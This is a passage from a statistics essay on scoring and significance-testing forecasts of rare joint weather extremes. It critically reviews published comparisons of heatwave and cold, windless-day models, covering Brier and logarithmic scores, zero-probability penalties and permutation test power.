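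But the two tests have different null hypotheses, and we should choose one before seeing the results. The limit of 2⁻ᵏ also applies to the logarithmic score, because if B always gives the higher probability, it still scores better only on event days. Four events are therefore too few for this score as well.

#### The infinite penalty

A forecast probability of 0 has an infinite logarithmic score if the event happens. One such day makes a model's average score infinite. If both models forecast 0 on a day when the event happens, the difference between their scores is undefined.

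The logarithmic score treats a forecast of 0 as if the event were impossible, which is a serious problem for probabilities counted from simulations. A model with a true joint probability of 0.0025 will often produce no joint exceedance in 56 simulations, so the resulting forecast will be 0 even though the event is possible in the model.

Forecasters can replace a forecast of 0 with a small positive number. *Predicting Failures of Point Forecasts* (2011) uses an adjustment of this kind to score yes-or-no forecasts and notes that it introduces some bias. If the event happens, replacing 0 with 0.001 gives a score of 6.9, while replacing it with 0.000001 gives 13.8. Forecasters can also use (K + ½)/(M + 1), where K of M simulations contain the event. With no events in 56 simulations, this gives 0.0088, which avoids an extreme penalty but is more than three times the true probability of 0.0025.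 The analyst therefore needs to choose the adjustment in advance and check whether other reasonable choices change the ranking.

Very small positive forecasts can also dominate the average. Serafini and colleagues warn that a few observations can influence scores of this kind too much. Errors in the observations make this worse. Paleka and colleagues show that if some outcomes are recorded incorrectly, a forecaster can get a better logarithmic score by keeping probabilities away from 0 and 1 than by stating the true ones. A faulty thermometer could cause such an error in records of joint exceedances.

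### Both scores in the rare-event limit

Baggio and Muzy worked out how both scores change as an event becomes rarer. They compared two ways to forecast whether a quantity at one place will exceed a threshold. The direct model learns only from whether each past value exceeded the threshold. The full-distribution model learns from the values themselves and then calculates the probability of an exceedance.

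In the mathematical model, the quantity is the sum of a predictable part and random noise, both normally distributed. As the event probability p tends to zero, the full-distribution model's mean squared error in the probability becomes much smaller than the direct model's, with the ratio of the two proportional to p ln(1/p). This is because the direct model has fewer exceedances to use, while the full-distribution model still uses every value.

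The errors of both models shrink in absolute terms as p falls, and so does the gap between their Brier scores. But the base-rate score, p(1 − p), shrinks faster than the direct model's error, so this error has a growing effect on the Brier skill score. For the logarithmic score, the gap between the direct model and the full-distribution model is approximately

$$\frac{V_1}{2N}-\frac{V_2}{N}\cdot\frac{\eta^2}{1+\eta^2}\cdot p\ln\frac1p$$

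Here N is the number of training cases, η² is the variance of the noise divided by that of the predictable part, and V₁ and V₂ are positive constants that depend on the models. As p tends to zero, the second term disappears and the logarithmic gap approaches V₁/(2N), while the Brier gap approaches zero. Both scores favour the full-distribution model.

The results for real weather forecasts were similar. Six hours ahead, the logarithmic scores were:

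| Event | Approximate probability | Direct model | Full-distribution model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong wind | 0.05 | 0.129 | 0.111 | 0.018 |
| Strong wind | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Heavy rain | 0.04 | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.011 |
| Heavy rain | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.012 |

As the event became ten times rarer, both models' scores for rain fell sharply, but the gap between them hardly changed. For wind, the gap narrowed, but by less than the scores fell. In forecasts one hour ahead, the gap stayed close to 0.01 for wind and between 0.006 and 0.007 for rain. The Brier skill score fell for both models as events became rarer. For the rarest rainfall six hours ahead, the direct model did worse than always forecasting the base rate, while the full-distribution model still did better.

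The mathematical result assumes that the full-distribution model has the right form and that the number of exceedances in the training data grows without limit, even as p falls. It therefore does not cover training data with only a few events. It is also about expected scores, so a gap that persists in the limit can still be hard to detect in a short test period.

### When ten observations are enough

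Some permutation tests have good power with very few observations. *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* simulated maps of randomly scattered points and compared the correct model with five slightly wrong ones. The wrong models included one that moved the pattern a little, one that spread the points too widely and one that predicted 5% too many points. The study ran 45,000 permutation tests, each using between 1 and 15 maps.

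With ten or more maps, the tests were generally good at identifying the correct model, except when comparing it with the model that had 5% too many points. The logarithmic score almost always gave the lowest average p-values. A score based on the estimated density of points gave averages nearly as low with a suitable amount of smoothing.

Ten maps are enough because each contains about 100 points, and the position of every point helps show whether the model is right. That gives about 1,000 points, whereas ten days give only ten yes-or-no outcomes for a joint exceedance.

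The exception follows from the same arithmetic as the sample sizes for joint exceedances. The model that predicts 5% too many points has the right spatial pattern, so its error is detectable only from the number of points. The expected number per map is 100 under the correct model and 105 under the wrong one, but the actual number typically varies by about 10. Detecting this error with 80% power using the logarithmic score would take about 100 maps, or 10,000 points.

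## Published comparisons of joint-exceedance forecasts

In *Using spatial extreme-value theory with machine learning*, Koh, Steinfeld and Martius (2025) tested whether modelling the dependence between places improves forecasts of joint heat in Western Europe. Their spatial model scored better than a model of independent extremes in almost every comparison, but none of these improvements was statistically significant.

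### The spatial model and its rival

Koh and colleagues used daily summer temperatures from ERA5 at 120 grid points. They removed the linear warming trend at each grid point, so the forecasts concern heat relative to that trend. They then fitted their models to the summers of 1959–2017 and tested them on those of 2018–2022.

The models describe only days on which the whole region is hot, called r-exceedances, where r is a summary of the temperature map. Here r is the mean over an area that includes London, Paris and Amsterdam, and the threshold is its 95th percentile. The training summers contain 272 r-exceedances and the test summers contain 40. Those 40 are 8.7% of the 460 test days, compared with the 5% expected from the threshold, so regional heat was unusually frequent in the test period even after the researchers removed the trend.

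The spatial model has three parts, all built from boosted trees. These are long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. One part forecasts whether an r-exceedance will happen. The other two are trained only on r-exceedance days and forecast how hot each grid point will be and how far the heat will extend. The main predictors are maps of high and low pressure over Europe and the Atlantic, averaged over the previous five days, and soil moisture, averaged over the previous fifteen.

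The extent of the heat determines γ in the Brown–Resnick model:

$$\gamma=\left(\frac{\text{distance}}{L}\right)^{1.27}$$

The trees forecast a new length L for each day. For 18 July 2022, during the heatwave in which UK temperatures first exceeded 40°C, L was about 610 km. In the limit of high thresholds, this length gives a conditional probability of about 0.72 for two places 210 km apart and about 0.37 for Paris and Berlin.

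The rival model uses the same forecasts of local heat but treats the grid points as independent on r-exceedance days, so it multiplies their probabilities. Any difference in score should therefore come only from how the two models treat dependence between grid points. Koh and colleagues chose this rival because climate scientists commonly fit extremes at each location separately.

The part that forecasts r-exceedances performed well, giving a randomly chosen day with an r-exceedance a higher probability than a randomly chosen day without one about 90% of the time. But this does not affect the comparison with the rival, which takes the r-exceedance as given.

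### Sixteen comparisons

Koh and colleagues paired the grid points containing London, Paris, Berlin and Amsterdam each with a randomly chosen neighbouring grid point, roughly 130 to 250 km away. (The scores therefore do not test forecasts for Paris and Berlin together. For that pair, the researchers show only that the observed temperatures on two hot days fell within the range of 200 simulations, which a model with too wide a spread would also achieve.)

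Koh and colleagues set the thresholds at the 40th, 50th, 60th and 70th percentiles of each point's temperatures on the 272 training r-exceedance days. They kept the thresholds low enough to leave a useful number of events. The temperature at each point exceeds the lowest threshold on 60% of those days, although that threshold is still warm, at 2.2 degrees above normal in Paris.

Each cell below gives the spatial model's mean Brier score, then the independent model's, and in brackets the one-sided p-value from 10,000 permutations:

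| City | 40th percentile | 50th | 60th | 70th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.28, 0.34 (0.20) | 0.25, 0.30 (0.28) | 0.20, 0.23 (0.38) | 0.11, 0.11 (0.48) |
| Paris | 0.28, 0.37 (0.14) | 0.27, 0.35 (0.21) | 0.26, 0.34 (0.24) | 0.16, 0.18 (0.41) |
| Berlin | 0.27, 0.36 (0.16) | 0.28, 0.36 (0.22) | 0.25, 0.32 (0.28) | 0.26, 0.33 (0.27) |
| Amsterdam | 0.34, 0.39 (0.21) | 0.34, 0.39 (0.28) | 0.33, 0.39 (0.30) | 0.26, 0.29 (0.36) |

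The spatial model has the lower score in 15 cells and ties in one. Its score in the tied cell is probably slightly lower before rounding, since an exact tie would give a p-value of at least 0.5. The smallest p-value is 0.14, so even in that cell, randomly assigned model labels would produce a lead at least as large about one time in seven.

### Which units and which days?

The original table lists the scores as whole numbers, such as 28, and mentions a factor of 100 only for the p-values. A Brier score can't be 28, so the scores are presumably scaled by the same factor. A factor of 1,000 would make that score 0.028, which is implausibly good for events this common.

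It is less clear which days enter each average. The caption describes joint exceedances given an r-exceedance, which implies all 40 days at every threshold. But Koh and colleagues also refer to the probability that the second place exceeds the threshold given that the first does, and write that higher thresholds leave fewer observations to average, which implies only the days when the city itself exceeded the threshold. Either choice is fair if the forecast probability is conditioned on the same event that selects the days. But scoring the joint probability only on days when the city exceeded the threshold would favour the spatial model, because its forecasts are higher.

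London's scores at the highest threshold fit the first reading. On an average r-exceedance day, the independent model should give a joint probability of about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Five joint exceedances in 40 days would then produce the reported score of 0.11. Under the second reading, the model's forecast for the neighbouring point would be about 0.3, and a score of 0.11 would mean that the neighbour exceeded on only about 5% of London's hot days, which is implausible for two adjacent points.

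The p-values, however, are too large for a paired test on 40 separate days. If two models share the same local probabilities and one adds positive dependence, their joint probabilities can differ by at most 0.25, and the paired score difference d can't exceed about 0.35 on any day. Even if d were that large every day, the standard error of the mean would be 0.35/√40 ≈ 0.055. Paris's lead of 0.09 at the lowest threshold would then have a p-value of about 0.05 at most, but the reported value is 0.14.

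Possible explanations are that the averages contain fewer than 40 days, that the test gave neighbouring days the same sign, or that it shuffled the scores freely instead of swapping them in pairs. Koh and colleagues don't describe the permutation in enough detail to tell which. If they shuffled freely, a paired test on the same scores could give much smaller p-values, so their study may contain more evidence for the spatial model than they report.

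### Often worse than a constant forecast

A constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. The spatial model's score is higher than that in 11 of the 16 cells and equal to it in two, and the independent model's is higher in 13. The table doesn't include the 0.25 baseline, so a reader who compares only the two models could easily miss how often both score above it.

Koh and colleagues accurately describe the table as showing good *relative* performance, but in the main text they also refer to "good predictive skill" in modelling the dependence, which these scores don't show. If Amsterdam's 0.34 were the expected score, the forecasts would typically miss the true probability by at least 0.3. Chance may explain some of the poor scores, since the standard error of a score of 0.28 over 40 days could be as large as 0.07.

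Both models would do well if Koh and colleagues used the doubled formula from Brier's 1950 article, which they cite. A constant forecast of 0.5 would then score 0.50, and both models would beat it in every cell.

If the scores really are this poor, the spatial model's lead might not come from modeling dependence better. Its higher joint probabilities also help when the local probabilities are too low. Suppose two places each have a true probability of 0.7 and are independent, so the true joint probability is 0.49. If both models put the local probabilities at 0.6, the independent model forecasts 0.36. A model that wrongly adds dependence might forecast 0.50 and score better. The local probabilities may have been too low here because regional heat was unusually frequent in the test summers. Scoring the local forecasts separately would reveal such an error.

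Koh and colleagues also examined the dependence more directly. For every pair of grid points, they calculated how often one exceeded its 75th percentile on test days when the other did, and plotted the result against distance. The spatial model's average forecast followed the data much better than versions with L fixed at about 105 km or 5,500 km. The 120 grid points give 7,140 pairs, but these all come from the same 40 days, and a typical point exceeds its 75th percentile on only about ten of those days.

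### What 15 leads out of 16 are worth

The 16 comparisons are far from independent, because they all draw on the same summers and the thresholds overlap. If they were independent and the models equally good, the probability that the spatial model would lead in at least 15 of them would be only 0.0003.

At the lowest threshold, the four cities have p-values of 0.14 to 0.21. We estimate that a combined test would give a p-value of about 0.03 if their score differences were independent and about 0.18 if the differences always moved together. London, Paris and Amsterdam often share a heatwave, so the combined p-value is probably closer to 0.18.

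The 40 days also contain fewer than 40 independent pieces of evidence, because hot days come in spells. Koh and colleagues fit the models assuming that days are independent once the predictors are known, and they don't group consecutive days. They argue that pressure patterns and soil moisture drive most of the heat. However, the five-day pressure averages for two successive days share four of their five days, so a forecast that is wrong about a heatwave on Monday will probably be wrong on Tuesday too. If the test gave each day its own sign, giving each spell one sign instead would probably raise the p-values further.

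The researchers say a longer record would help, because they had only 40 r-exceedance days, and they call the evaluation of very extreme events an open problem. If Paris's lead at the lowest threshold is real and the scores remain as variable as the p-value implies, a test would need about 210 r-exceedance days to reach 80% power. For London at the 60th percentile, it would need about 2,600.

The 64 summers from 1959 to 2022 contain 312 such days. The researchers could score all of them by leaving out a few whole summers at a time and refitting the models to the rest. That might settle the question for Paris at the lowest threshold, but not for London at the higher thresholds.

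### Cold, still days in Europe

Tedesco and colleagues asked a similar question about winter days that are both cold and nearly windless. They compared a Gaussian copula with a model that has the same marginal probabilities but no correlation. Their data cover 1979–2021 on a grid of about 30,000 boxes, and they made a separate comparison for each box, month and weather regime. A weather regime is one of four recurring pressure patterns over the North Atlantic and Europe, each typically lasting six to ten days.

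Accounting for the correlation significantly improved the Brier skill score only in limited parts of Northern and Central Europe, mainly in January and February. Joint probabilities above 0.1 coincided with a significant improvement in only a few places, under one regime in January and another in February. Under a third regime, accounting for the correlation did not significantly improve the score. The researchers conclude that doing so is essential, which is a stronger claim than these maps support for Europe as a whole.

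Tedesco and colleagues state that they used permutation tests at the 10% level, but they don't state what they permuted. They might have swapped the two models' scores within each day, as in the test described earlier, or shuffled the wind data relative to the temperatures, which tests whether cold and weak wind are related at all. We can rule out a test that only shuffled the joint outcomes among days in the same month and regime. Each model's forecast does not vary across those days, so the shuffling would leave both scores unchanged.

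The choice matters because the researchers report no separate test period and apparently estimated the correlations from the same days they scored. Of two constant forecasts, the one closer to the observed event frequency has the better score. If the marginal probabilities fit well, a correlation fitted to the same days moves the copula's forecast towards that frequency. The copula will therefore nearly always score better, even where the true correlation is zero.

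However, a small lead need not be significant. Suppose that the fitted copula matches the observed frequency exactly, that the true correlation is zero and that the days are independent. At the 10% level, swapping the models' scores within days would then give a false alarm in only about 1% of boxes, or about 300 per map. Shuffling wind against temperature, and refitting the copula each time, would give one in about 10% of boxes, or about 3,000. The false alarms would tend to form patches that look like real weather patterns, because neighbouring boxes share the same days. Without knowing which test the researchers used, we can't say how many significant boxes to expect by chance.

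The problem is worse because the regimes persist. The about 330 days for a given month and regime over the 43 years come from perhaps 35 to 55 separate episodes.

Their forecasts of single variables also show that a skill score can overstate how well a model predicts events. For weak wind alone, the skill relative to a forecast based only on the month reached 0.99. Such values can arise where an event almost never happens. If the reference forecast is 0.05, the model forecasts 0.005 and no event occurs, the skill is 1 − 0.005²/0.05² = 0.99. The model achieves this skill by correctly forecasting a very low probability in that regime, without predicting any events.

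### A significant result for the wrong model

The strongest claim of certainty is based on simulated data. One task in the competition that Belzile and colleagues entered supplied 10,000 observations of 50 variables, which fell into five clusters. Two clusters of eight variables appeared to have asymptotically dependent extremes, and the team compared three models for them: the logistic model, in which one number sets the strength of the dependence; the Hüsler–Reiß model, a counterpart of Brown–Resnick for a fixed set of variables; and the Heffernan–Tawn model, which describes the other variables given that one of them is extreme.

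One paper fitted each model to six of the eight variables and predicted how often the other two would exceed their 99th percentiles together. It repeated this for all 28 pairs and did the same for groups of three, comparing predicted with observed frequencies rather than scoring forecasts of individual cases. This works because all pairs in a cluster appeared to have the same dependence, so six variables contain information about the other two.

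For pairs in the first cluster, the error measure was 6.4 for the logistic model, 11.5 for Heffernan–Tawn and 12.3 for Hüsler–Reiß. The logistic model also had the smallest error in every other comparison. Belzile and colleagues report that all the differences were significant at the 1% level, but they don't name the test.

Their measure is closely related to the Brier score, and with constant forecasts both rank two models by how far their forecasts are from the observed frequency. We can therefore use the Brier score to assess how convincing the result would be if each observation were a test case. For any one pair, about 50 of the 10,000 observations are joint exceedances. By the team's formula, the typical error in the conditional probability is about 0.034 for the logistic model and 0.065 for Hüsler–Reiß. With errors of that size, the logistic model's lead in Brier score for a single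 pair would be at most 0.7 standard errors, so the one-sided p-value would be no lower than about 0.24.

The reported significance must therefore depend on combining the 28 pairs. Combining them adds information, but much less than 28 independent pairs would, because they are formed from only eight variables measured in the same 10,000 observations. If the sample happens to contain too many joint extremes, most pairs will have the same excess. The six variables used for fitting will have it too, so leaving out variables does not protect against this error as leaving out observations would.

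The competition also revealed the true model. The organisers had drawn the data from a mixture of logistic models with different strengths of dependence, so the single logistic model was wrong. Its estimated dependence weakened as the threshold rose, which makes extrapolation unreliable. Belzile and colleagues submitted the Heffernan–Tawn estimates instead. The models gave clearly different answers to one of the competition's questions, how likely all eight variables in the first cluster were to pass a level that each exceeds once in 300 observations:

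| Model | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Heffernan–Tawn | 0.0015 |
| Logistic | 0.0010 |
| Hüsler–Reiß | 0.0006 |

The team found afterwards that fitting the models above a much lower threshold would have brought the estimates closer to the truth, whichever method they used. A test had shown, at the 1% level, which model best matched pairs and triples near the 99th percentile, but the choice of threshold affected the final estimates more.

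### Why the reported certainty differs so much

The number of joint exceedances behind each comparison varies less than one would expect from the p-values. A comparison by Belzile and colleagues uses about 50 joint exceedances per pair. One by Tedesco and colleagues uses about 33 where the joint probability is 0.1. Koh and colleagues may have had only five for London at the highest threshold, but probably 20 or more at the lowest.

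Each study's choice of what to treat as independent evidence matters more. Belzile and colleagues base their certainty on overlapping pairs of variables. Tedesco and colleagues test thousands of boxes that share the same weather, and fit the correlations to the same days they score. Koh and colleagues use fewer days, but they are the only ones of the three to score forecasts for years after those used to fit the models. Their p-values of 0.14 to 0.48 are therefore a more realistic indication of how much can be learned from five summers, despite the doubts about how those values arose.
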